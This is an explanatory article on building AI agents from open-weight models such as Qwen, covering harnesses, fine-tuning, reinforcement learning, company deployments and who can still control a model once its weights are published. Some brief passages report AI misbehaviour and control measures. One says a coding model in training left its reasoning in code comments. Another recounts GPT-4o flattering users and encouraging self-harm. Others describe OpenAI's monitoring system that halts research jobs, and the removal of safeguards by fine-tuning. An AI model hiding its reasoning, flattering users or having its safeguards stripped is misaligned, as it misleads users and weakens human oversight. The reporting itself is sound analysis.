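# Open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen as building blocks for AI agents, and what this means for control

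## Open weights, agents and the Qwen models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Anyone can then download the model, change it and run it on their own machines. Many people use these models to build agents, which are programs in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, is a common starting point for these agents.

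### Weights, code and training data

A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with its weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A phone keyboard that suggests "you" after "thank" does the same on a small scale. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well.

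Companies often call the publication of weights "open source", as Alibaba (2026) did when it announced that it had open-sourced Qwen3.5. *The Open Source AI Definition* requires more. It comes from the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has long judged which software licences count as open source. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's (2025) summary of the final text of October 2024, a developer must also release the complete code that trains and runs the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one, though the data themselves may stay private. Alibaba's largest open model did not meet this standard at its launch in August 2026. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists both its training data and its training methods as undisclosed. A dental practice that runs such a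 model can alter it but cannot check which medical texts it was trained on.

### Hosted models and self-hosting

Most people use AI through hosted models, which run on the developer's servers. The developer receives every request and can read or refuse it. Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on hardware that the user owns or rents. A dental practice that wants summaries of patients' letters has to send them to a supplier if it uses a hosted model, but can keep them in the building if it runs a model on its own computer there.

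A middle option is for another company to download the weights and sell access to the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, tried Alibaba's open model this way through a service called OpenRouter. Such requests pass through the host's machines and need not reach Alibaba.

The model that developers release for download usually differs somewhat from the one they host. Qwen's model card (its documentation page) for the open Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B describes a text-only model that must reason at length before every answer. The hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max, also accepts images, can answer without the reasoning step, and comes with Alibaba's built-in tools.

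### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. The practice could train the model on several thousand of its past letters to patients until the model's drafts sounded like the practice's own. The result is a new set of weights, which the practice can keep private or publish. A model made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing existing models is called a derivative model.

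Adapting a Qwen model no longer takes much expertise. Qwen's page for Qwen4-35B-A3B on Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models, includes an instruction that users can paste into a coding agent. The agent then asks which data to train on, fine-tunes the model and publishes the result as a new model. The American chipmaker NVIDIA also offers software for adapting the much larger, 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 to a particular field.

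It can be unclear whose model a derivative is. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026) is a compressed copy of Alibaba's weights. NVIDIA distributes it under its own licence agreement but states that it neither owns nor developed the model.

### Agents and harnesses

A model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, a developer runs the model in a loop. Suppose a patient writes to a medical practice to move an appointment. The model reads the message and outputs a request to see the calendar. An ordinary program fetches the calendar and adds it to the model's input. The model then picks a free slot and drafts an e-mail, which the program sends. When the patient replies, the loop repeats.

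That ordinary program is called the harness. It runs the loop, stores the agent's memory, and gives the agent its tools and permissions. The practice could set its harness to let the agent open the calendar freely but hold every outgoing e-mail until a receptionist approves it. Because this rule is outside the weights, it works the same way whichever model the agent uses.

Models and harnesses are largely interchangeable. Qwen's page for the small model Qwen3-4B lists the commands for connecting it to OpenClaw, a freely available harness. One command starts the model as a server on the user's own computer, another registers that server as OpenClaw's default model (with an option named "accept-risk"), and a third sends the agent its first message. Alibaba also tests Qwen in a competitor's harness. For DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Qwen's team ran its flagship model in both Claude Code,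 made by the American company Anthropic, and a simpler harness called mini-SWE-agent. The team reported the higher score, which came from Claude Code. A published score for an agent therefore measures the model and the harness together.

### How to read a name such as Qwen4-35B-A3B

A model's size is its number of parameters, nearly all of which are weights. A dense model, such as Qwen3-4B with its 4 billion parameters, uses all of them to produce each token. Most large Qwen models are now mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

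Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 92 layers, each containing 512 blocks of weights called experts. When a token reaches a layer, a small component called a router scores the experts and sends the token to the 10 with the highest scores. One further expert processes every token. The layer then combines the experts' results and passes the output on. The term "expert" is slightly misleading because no block is assigned a subject such as law or medicine. Any division of labour between the experts develops during training.

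The name shows that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion, or about 4 per cent, are active for each token. Similarly, the name Qwen4-35B-A3B denotes a fourth-generation Qwen model with 35 billion main parameters, of which about 3 billion are active.

For anyone running the model at home, the active parameter count largely determines how much calculation each token takes, and so how fast the model answers. The total count determines how much memory it needs, because the router may select any expert at any moment. At two bytes each, 35 billion parameters take up 70 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary graphics card holds. Users can shrink the model by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits with some loss of accuracy. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from a company that makes software for running models locally, gives sizes of 20.5 to 24.7 gigabytes for versions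 at about four bits per weight, and recommends one of them for devices with 24 gigabytes. According to Willison, the older Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was an 807-gigabyte download, and still 94 gigabytes in its most compressed form.

Hugging Face counts 57 billion parameters for Qwen4-35B-A3B, 22 billion more than the name indicates. Most of the extra parameters belong to a lookup table of short word sequences. The model needs only a few rows of the table at a time, so Unsloth's software can leave the table on disk and keep memory free for the rest of the model.

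### The Qwen releases, 2023 to 2026

Alibaba opened a test version of Qwen in April 2023. That August it released its first open weights, for a 7-billion-parameter model, and in December it released a 72-billion-parameter model. Over the next two years, the company released the weights of many small and medium-sized models but usually made its most advanced ones available only through its own cloud service.

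Agents became more prominent with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which Alibaba released on 16 February 2026 and presented as a foundation for agents that interpret what is on a phone or computer screen and then act. However, *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Qwen3.7-Max, the flagship Alibaba released in May, had closed weights, as top-tier Qwen models had since late 2025.

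In August, Alibaba released the weights of a "Max" model for the first time. It launched the hosted Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and promised the weights for the following week (Alibaba, 2026). The company reported that in an internal test the model had worked on its own for 16 days to build a new agent framework, which Alibaba then published. The weights were released on 12 August as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, under a custom licence.

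Alibaba launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November without open weights. Customers can reach it only through the company's own apps and its API, the interface through which other programs send requests. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8 was the only Max model whose weights Alibaba had ever released, so the closed launch looks more like a return to the company's usual practice.

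Less than three weeks later, on 4 December, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for coding and long agent tasks that accepts text, images and video. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone download the model, modify it and use it commercially.

Qwen models have improved quickly on the DeepSWE test. On version 1.1, Qwen3.7-Max scored 21.6 and Qwen3.8-Max 56.6, and Qwen4-Max reached 75.7 in November. The small Qwen4-35B-A3B, which fits on a single consumer graphics card once compressed, scored 61.8, higher than the 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship of four months earlier.

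### Other open-weight families

Most of Qwen's closest rivals are also Chinese. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in early 2025 with R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, launched on 16 July 2026, caused the greatest stir since R1, according to Fortune (2026). Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot said made it the largest open model in the world. Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, publishes the GLM series. Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026) reports that MiniMax, of Shanghai, announced a new model in the same week as Qwen3.8-Max and also promised to open it.

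Meta's Llama is the oldest of the well-known American open-weight families, and Alibaba based the first Qwen on its architecture. Google publishes Gemma, whose fourth version came out in April 2026 under the Apache 2.0 license. Microsoft's Phi models are small, and one of them can run on a phone. OpenAI, which keeps its main models closed, released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025.

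Open models are slightly behind the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) put the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) described a gap of only several months.

### Three meanings of "control"

People who argue about open weights all talk about control, but they use the word for three different things.

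One is preventing misuse by others. Suppose a fraudster downloads the same Qwen model as the dental practice to write convincing fake invoices. The developer of a hosted model could refuse the requests or close the account, but the developer of an open-weight model has no account to close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that outsiders can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use, more easily than a hosted model's, and that nobody can reverse a release. Whoever runs the model can also switch off any filters placed around it, as the *Singapore Consensus* points out.

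Control can also mean that a deployer, the company or person who puts an agent to work, has command of that agent. The practice wants to know what its agent is doing with the calendar and the mailbox, and to be able to limit, correct or stop it. Open weights help in one way, because no supplier can withdraw the model or change it overnight. But they also leave the practice to do its own monitoring, which a hosting company might otherwise have shared.

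Open weights also affect a state's power over what people use on its territory. A government that wants to ban a hosted model, or impose conditions on it, can go to the company that runs the servers. It has no single company to go to when the model is a file on thousands of private computers. But if the servers are abroad, the government may worry more about its clinics' dependence on a foreign firm, and running the weights on domestic machines removes that dependence.

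One decision can therefore strengthen one of the three and weaken another. By keeping Qwen4-Max closed, Alibaba kept the ability to turn the fraudster away. But this also means that a dental practice in Lyon that builds its agent on Qwen4-Max needs Alibaba's continued permission to run it, and that the French government has to deal with a company in Hangzhou if it wants the model changed.

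## How a downloaded model is made into an agent

A company that wants to run an agent without a supplier's permission starts with downloaded weights and adds everything else itself. Suppose a furniture shop gets 3,000 e-mails a week about late deliveries, damaged goods and returns, and wants an agent to handle the routine ones.

### Fitting the model onto a machine

The shop picks Qwen4-35B-A3B and downloads a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. Its 35 billion weights take up 140 billion bits, or 17.5 gigabytes.

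Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the compression program has to round. A common method splits the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale per block. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.32 is stored as the whole number 3, and the model later calculates with 0.3 instead of 0.32. A 16-bit scale shared by 32 weights adds half a bit to each, which brings the total to 19.7 gigabytes. Many compression programs also keep the layers most affected by rounding at a higher precision, so "four-bit" files are usually larger than the number of weights times four bits.

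Besides the weights and the model's table of short word sequences, the machine needs room for the intermediate results that the model stores for every token in a conversation to avoid recalculating them. These can take up a lot of space in a long exchange full of tool results. According to TechNode, Qwen4-35B-A3B limits this growth by combining linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a numerical summary of fixed size, with sparse attention, which uses only some of the earlier tokens.

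A program such as vLLM or Ollama then loads the weights and handles requests. The shop can choose among four levels of reasoning effort or switch reasoning off. It might use no reasoning for "Where is my parcel?" and the highest level for a disputed refund.

### One request, step by step

A customer writes that her new table arrived with a scratched top and asks for a replacement. The harness puts together a prompt from the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a description of each tool the model may use. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, uses a typical format for these descriptions. Each tool has an entry in JSON, a plain-text data format, with a name, a short explanation and the tool's parameters and their types. The shop's order search might be named `find_order`, with the explanation "Finds an order by its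 number" and one parameter, a whole number.

The model produces text as it always does, but its training included many examples of tool calls, so the text can be a call such as this one:

`{"name": "find_order", "arguments": {"order_number": 48213}}`

The call has no effect on the shop's systems until the harness runs it. The harness picks the call out of the text, checks that the tool exists and that the order number is a whole number, and runs the search with the shop's own password. It adds the result (one oak table, €640, delivered on Tuesday) to the prompt and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a call to the stock list. The harness fetches the answer, adds it to the prompt, and runs the model a third time. The model then outputs a call that would create a replacement order. The shop has set its harness to require an employee's approval for any order above €500, so the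 loop pauses until someone clicks "approve". After that, the model drafts a reply to the customer, and since the draft contains no tool call, the loop ends.

The model retains nothing about the case between calls, so the harness sends it the whole text each time, with the latest tool call and its result added. If the model never produces a final answer, the harness needs another way to stop. Su, Diao and colleagues set a limit of 50 turns.

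A tool call has a strict structure because an ordinary program has to read it, but developers have not settled on one structure. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) tests research agents in twelve languages. One agent, the Qwen-based Tongyi DeepResearch, writes its calls between tags in the running text, while the others use OpenAI's function-calling format. A company that swaps one model for another may therefore have to adjust its harness, even if both models are free to download.

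### How errors multiply

An agent that gets almost every step right can still fail often, because tasks take many steps. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of success and no error can be repaired, a 20-step task has an 82 per cent chance of success (0.99²⁰). At 95 per cent per step, the chance falls to 36 per cent. To complete nine out of ten such tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.5 per cent of its steps right.

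Twenty steps is not unusual. The Kotlin programming language project ranks coding agents (Kotlin, 2026), and in November the top seven averaged between 13 and 82 steps per task. The agent that averaged 82 steps completed 69.7 per cent of its tasks. If it had got each step right 99 per cent of the time and repaired no errors, it would have completed only 44 per cent, so it must either have made fewer errors or have corrected many of them.

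Coding agents have a good chance of correcting their mistakes because they can run the program and see whether it fails. But the shop's agent gets no error message if it sends the replacement table to the wrong address, and the shop hears about it a week later. The shop can compensate by adding checks to the harness, such as comparing the delivery address with the original order before placing a new one.

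### Fine-tuning on recorded work

The downloaded model was not trained on the shop's rules or its way of writing to customers. The shop can fine-tune it on records of finished cases, each with the customer's message, the tool calls, the results and the final reply. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the calls and replies in the records. The model usually isn't trained to predict the tool results, because the harness supplies those when the agent runs.

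Airbnb, the American short-term rental company, tried a version of this with its support staff. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 employees saw two suggested replies for each customer message. They marked which was better, whether they would use it, which help documents were relevant and what was missing. After more than 5,000 cases, the team trained its models on these notes. The share of correct replies rose from 85.1 to 88.2 per cent, and a score for helpfulness rose from 0.658 to 0.713. Updates took weeks, compared with three months when such data was collected separately. The team repeated the training on Qwen2.5-32B and several Llama models, and the small and medium-sized ones improved consistently.

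The results depended heavily on which records the team used. Training a model on all the replies that employees had rated clearly better raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766, but the model's citations less often matched the documents employees had used. When the team kept only the preferred replies that employees had also adopted, citations became more accurate than before training, and helpfulness was 0.718. A furniture shop that trained only on the replies customers liked best could similarly end up with an agent that gives pleasant answers based on the wrong returns policy.

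Some of the gain can come from rewriting the rules a model follows instead of changing its weights. In *LLM-Friendly Knowledge Representation for Customer Support*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) turned Airbnb's support manuals into short entries with an intent (what the customer wants), a context (the conditions) and an action. An open model with 7 billion parameters chose the right action in 16 per cent of cases with the original manuals and in 51 per cent with the rewritten ones. Having the model reason before answering raised this to 70 per cent, and fine-tuning it on artificial examples raised it to 85 per cent.

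A much larger model reached 92 per cent, but took 46 seconds per answer, compared with the small model's 4.5. In a live trial, employees who received the small model's suggestions spent 13 per cent less time on a case, while those who had to wait for the large one spent 3 per cent more. The researchers ran this only as an experiment and wrote that Airbnb would not use it in its products.

### Low-rank adapters

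Changing all 35 billion weights takes far more memory than running the model, because the training program has to store several further numbers for each weight that it adjusts. Companies can avoid most of this with low-rank adapters, often called LoRA, which Airbnb's team used in its pilot. The method leaves the original weights W as they are and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices (tables of numbers) called B and A:

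W′ = W + BA

A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. In a rank-16 adapter, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Their product gives a correction for every entry in W, but training sets only the 131,072 numbers in B and A, 0.8 per cent as many as in W. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before.

Every row of the correction is a mixture of the same 16 patterns, so the adapter cannot change each weight independently. It can still usually teach a tone of voice, an output format or a set of shop rules, since these mostly redirect abilities the model already has. It is less suited to teaching a model a large new field.

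A variant called QLoRA stores the original weights at 4-bit precision during training, so it needs even less memory. The finished adapter is a small file, so the shop could keep one for returns and another for deliveries and load either onto the same copy of Qwen. Fine-tuning of either kind can also weaken the model's safeguards, even when nobody intends it.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

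A model that learns only from records can at best copy what somebody has already done. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, a program checks the outcome, and training makes the behaviour in the successful attempts more likely. The shop could set up a copy of its order system, have the model handle the scratched-table case there, and then have a program check whether the right replacement order exists.

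A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, runs the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt gets a reward r and then an advantage A:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at the scratched-table case, and 2 succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success a score of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training raises the probability of all the tokens the model produced in the two successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in the other six. The method does not identify which step decided the outcome, but over thousands of tasks, useful steps appear more often in successful attempts, so their probability rises.

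Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate trivial differences. Suppose all 8 attempts succeed, but one loses a hundredth of a point for an untidy reply. The standard deviation is then tiny, and the untidy attempt scores −2.65, the same as if it had failed and the other seven had succeeded. Su, Diao and colleagues avoid this by discarding groups whose rewards hardly differ. The Cursor Research Team leaves out the division for the coding model described in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

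Good practice tasks are scarce, so Su, Diao and colleagues had language models generate them. For each of ten fields, a model produced a database, a set of tools, and tasks with the correct sequence of calls. The researchers threw out a task if the correct calls caused an error, if no model solved it in eight attempts, or if it needed no action. For the rest, an attempt counted as a success only if the database ended up in the right state, the right entries had changed, and the user had received the necessary information.

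### Routers and orchestrators

An agent can use more than one model. The simplest arrangement is a router, a small program or model that sends each request to one of several models. The furniture shop could use its own Qwen model for parcel queries and send letters that threaten legal action to a stronger hosted model. It would then pay a supplier only for the difficult cases, but that supplier would receive the shop's most sensitive letters.

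Besides sorting requests, an orchestrator runs the agent's loop and calls other models as tools, possibly several times within one task. Su, Diao and colleagues trained the open Qwen3-8B for this role. The reward was zero for a failed attempt, and for a successful one it depended on the cost, the time and how well the choice of tools matched the user's wishes. For instance, a user who wants searches to stay on local documents can give the local search tool a high weight. The resulting model, Orchestrator-8B, could search the web, run code, and call both open models such as Qwen3-32B and hosted ones such as GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship.

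The team tested it on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many academic fields), FRAMES (questions that require combining facts from several sources) and τ²-Bench (simulated customer service).

| Model running the loop | What it can call | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Average cost (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | nothing | 3.2 | 24.2 | – | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
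| Qwen3-8B | basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B | basic tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |

Orchestrator-8B beat GPT-5 at less than a third of the cost, but most of its ability came from the models it called. Before it was trained as an orchestrator, Qwen3-8B scored 4.7 on its own on Humanity's Last Exam and 30.6 when it could call other models, mostly GPT-5. The training added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds, because the orchestrator called the expensive models less often. GPT-5 did worse as an orchestrator than alone because it kept delegating work to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

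On τ²-Bench the lead over GPT-5 is doubtful, because OpenAI had reported 84.2 for its model and the researchers could reproduce only 77.7. The orchestrator adapted to helpers it had not used in training. With a different set that left out GPT-5, it scored 22.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, the highest of any model under the same conditions but far below the 37.1 it scored with the original set. Someone who downloads an orchestrator like this controls the model that assigns the work but still depends on hosting companies for much of the reasoning.

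Alibaba's own research agent from the same year has the skill trained into a single model. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), it is based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a version of Qwen that Alibaba had not yet trained for conversation. The agent answers research questions by searching the web over many steps. It scored 32.9 on Humanity's Last Exam and 43.4 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and Alibaba's team reports that it outperformed OpenAI's o3. It scored 90.6 on FRAMES, compared with 76.3 for Orchestrator-8B, but the two teams used different harnesses and tools, so we can't tell from these scores which model is better.

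### Are small models enough?

Several ToolOrchestra researchers had already argued in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) that most agents should run on small models. They observe that a typical agent sends every request to one large general model, although most of the requests are simple. An agent that only reads order numbers out of e-mails, for example, doesn't need a model with such broad abilities. They propose that companies record the requests their agents send to the large model, group them by type, and fine-tune a small model for each group.

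*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that takes the same side, adds that agents often lose more time to coordination and waiting for tools than to gaps in the model's knowledge. It still keeps large models as a fallback for long chains of reasoning, judgements that affect safety and combining very long texts.

Companies have since tested the idea. Bronsdon (2026) recounts in *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* that the software company Intercom was spending $250,000 a month on a GPT model for a single summarising task until it switched to a fine-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The best measurements come from Airbnb, though they are for a classifier and not a whole agent. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, an Airbnb article from November 2026, Gibson and Elmalaha compared how models performed at judging whether content breaks the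 company's rules on transparent pricing. Fine-tuning raised the score of a small open model, Google's Gemma4-E2B, from 0.563 to 0.902 out of 1, level with the best hosted models. The fine-tuned model answered in 35 milliseconds, against about 900 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and cost about a hundredth as much at Airbnb's volume. A 2,700-word prompt with worked examples helped the small models much less than fine-tuning did.

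The saving depends on volume, because a graphics card costs the same whether it is busy or idle. In Airbnb's test, the hosted models were cheaper below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute. The furniture shop would make only about three a minute, even if each of its 3,000 weekly e-mails took ten calls to the model. An agent's prompts are longer than a classifier's, which would lower the threshold somewhat, but a shop of this size would probably choose its own Qwen model for privacy or independence, not to save money. Gibson and Elmalaha also prefer a hosted model for tasks that change from week to week, since each change would require new training data.

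Combining models isn't always worthwhile either. In Kotlin's ranking, the agent Junie combined Claude Opus 5.5 with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna and completed 69.7 per cent of tasks at 35 cents each. Opus alone, in the harness Claude Code, completed 75.3 per cent at 84 cents each. But the mid-priced Claude Sonnet 5.5 alone completed 68.0 per cent at only 22 cents each.

### Airbnb's support assistant

In 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated how American companies use Chinese models. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The committees' November 2026 report describes in detail systems that companies rarely discuss in public.

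Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to the report, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), each day one assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts, and a fine-tuned model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb has no contract with Alibaba and has paid it nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

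In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company's support agent used 13 models, including Qwen and models from OpenAI and Google. He said Airbnb relied heavily on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap, and seldom used OpenAI's newest models in production (Fortune, 2025). By August 2026 the agent was resolving nearly 45 per cent of customer inquiries, according to PYMNTS's *Airbnb Tests AI Search After Automating 45% of Support* (2026).

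The assistant can change things in customers' accounts, so Airbnb surrounds it with checks. The engineer Weiping Peng outlined them in the summary of a QCon San Francisco talk, *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026). Ordinary code first strips disguised or encoded text from a customer's message. Fine-tuned classifiers then examine both the message and the assistant's draft reply for manipulation and harmful content, and the system tracks users who try repeatedly. These checks are all part of the harness, so Airbnb could keep them if it replaced Qwen.

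### DoorDash's code reviewer

DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers and had put 25 Chinese model families to use. It counted only families that had cost at least $5,000 in computing. Most would be easy to replace, though it estimated that replacing one could take up to six months.

The best-documented use is a system that checks programmers' changes before they go into DoorDash's software. One model, the scout, first looks through a change for suspicious places, and two others then examine these in depth. ZenML's *Building a production AI code review agent with high engineer acceptance* reports more than 10,000 reviews a week, each costing about $3 and taking about seven minutes. Programmers accepted 60.2 per cent of the findings that the system rated high or critical.

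In July 2026 DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang announced that the reviewer now combined an open and a hosted model. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* reports that the reviewer sends simpler work to Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and harder work to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. DoorDash had compared such pairs on 105 past changes, some with known faults and some without, to test whether a reviewer could find faults without raising false alarms.

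According to ZenML, the system found 537 real problems with Kimi as the scout and Fable as the reviewer. GPT-5.5 working alone found 164, at 75 cents per change. In one comparison, the two-stage approach took longer, at 725 seconds per change against 170. The cheaper model, Kimi, has a lot of influence because Fable may never examine a fault that Kimi does not flag.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Anysphere did much more than add an adapter. Its researchers compared several base models on knowledge of code and how well they predicted Anysphere's own code, and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. They then continued its original training on a large collection of text, mostly code. To check that this stage was worth the expense, they first tried three amounts of this training on a small Qwen model, and found that the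 versions that predicted code better also did better in the reinforcement learning that followed.

During reinforcement learning, the team adjusted all the model's weights and ran it in the same harness that Cursor's customers use. The model could read and edit files, run commands, and search the code and the web. When the text became too long, the model summarized its progress, and the training penalized a summary that lost something important if the task then failed.

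The researchers also had to correct habits that the training itself produced. At one point the model began to leave its reasoning in the comments of the code, and at another it stopped using any tool except the command line. A further penalty discouraged wasted effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x measures effort, such as tokens and tool calls, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 2, the formula reduces to x/(1 + x). The first unit of effort adds 0.5 to the penalty and the eleventh adds less than 0.01, so the penalty strongly favors finishing easy tasks quickly but puts little pressure on the model to give up on hard ones.

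Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Anysphere's own test, which uses real requests from the company's engineers, and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repair in several programming languages. Anysphere sells the model under its own name. The technical report identifies Kimi K2.5 as the base, but according to the House committees, this became public only after an independent developer recognised the model.

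## Who can still control a model after its weights are published

The developer of a hosted model can stop a fraudster at several points. It can check who its customers are before opening an account, filter their requests and the model's answers, and search its logs for signs of abuse. Once it finds the fraudster, it can suspend the account. If the model itself is faulty, the developer can correct it for every customer at once or withdraw it.

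All of these controls depend on running the servers. After a developer publishes the weights, other people run the model on their own servers and decide which controls to use.

| Control | The developer hosts the model | Another company hosts it | The user runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking customers | Developer | Host, for its own customers | Nobody, unless the download site checks |
| Filtering requests | Developer | Host | Only the user, who can switch the filter off |
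| Watching for abuse | Developer | Host, if it keeps logs | Only the user |
| Correcting the model | Developer, for everyone at once | Host, when it installs new weights | Only the user |
| Suspending accounts | Developer | Host, but the customer can go elsewhere | There is no account |
| Withdrawing the model | Developer | Host, from its own service only | Nobody but the user |

A hosting company has nearly as much power over its customers as the developer had, but a customer it turns away can try another host or download the weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapted a general set of safety measures for advanced AI to open-weight models. They found that customer checks, API filters and oversight of how customers use the model stop working for the developer, because it no longer controls the interface between the user and the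 model. Some of these researchers work at Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad), which publishes open weights itself and has no obvious reason to exaggerate this loss of control.

### Why a release cannot be reversed

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Deleting the official copy would have made the model harder to find, but people could still have used and shared the copies they already had. Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng as saying that published weights spread around the world within minutes.

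When a developer fixes a published model, the fix reaches only the people who install it. Suppose Alibaba discovered that Qwen4-35B-A3B sometimes refunds the wrong order, and published a repaired version. The furniture shop would have to hear about it, download the new weights, retrain its adapters for them and test the agent again. Companies that had built derivative models on the faulty version would have to do the same, and so would their users. Tse and colleagues warn that one unrepaired flaw in a popular base model can therefore cause failures in many products at once.

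Users can switch off any filters around the model. Tse and colleagues still recommend publishing some with the weights, because filters prevent accidents and stop misuse by people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. Safeguards trained into the weights are part of every copy, but fine-tuning can weaken them.

By contrast, OpenAI can quickly stop its own research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under training and, if it finds something dangerous, sends the job's number to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the server finds that it no longer has permission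 and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because servers briefly store earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes further controls for models that staff and customers use. Control Room covers only research, but any host could build something similar, because a hosted agent must request each new piece of text from the host's servers. The shop's self-hosted agent sends its requests to a computer in the back office, so only the shop can refuse them.

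The release is the last step a developer fully controls. Tse and colleagues give the example of Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The company first let selected security partners test the model, then opened access to more people and through its API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave it time to find problems while it could still correct them for everyone.

### Model-sharing sites

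Hugging Face and similar sites can delete a model or ask people to identify themselves before downloading it. Deletion matters most for people who can't modify a model themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and upload the result, which ordinary users then only have to download.

Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that Hugging Face struggles to identify and remove models that break its rules. A site can check an upload's description quickly, but the uploader may not have described the model honestly. Running the model on test questions takes more work, and finding out what it could do after further fine-tuning takes even more. A model that one site deletes can also reappear on another.

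### Hosts and their logs

A host such as OpenRouter can look up what a particular customer's agent did, which a model-sharing site cannot do. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to use the host's logs to find the person behind a harmful agent. Suppose an agent is sending threatening messages. The police, or the messaging service's abuse team, send a reply containing an unusual reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code ends up in the host's log. The investigators give the host the code and the approximate time, and the host finds the account.

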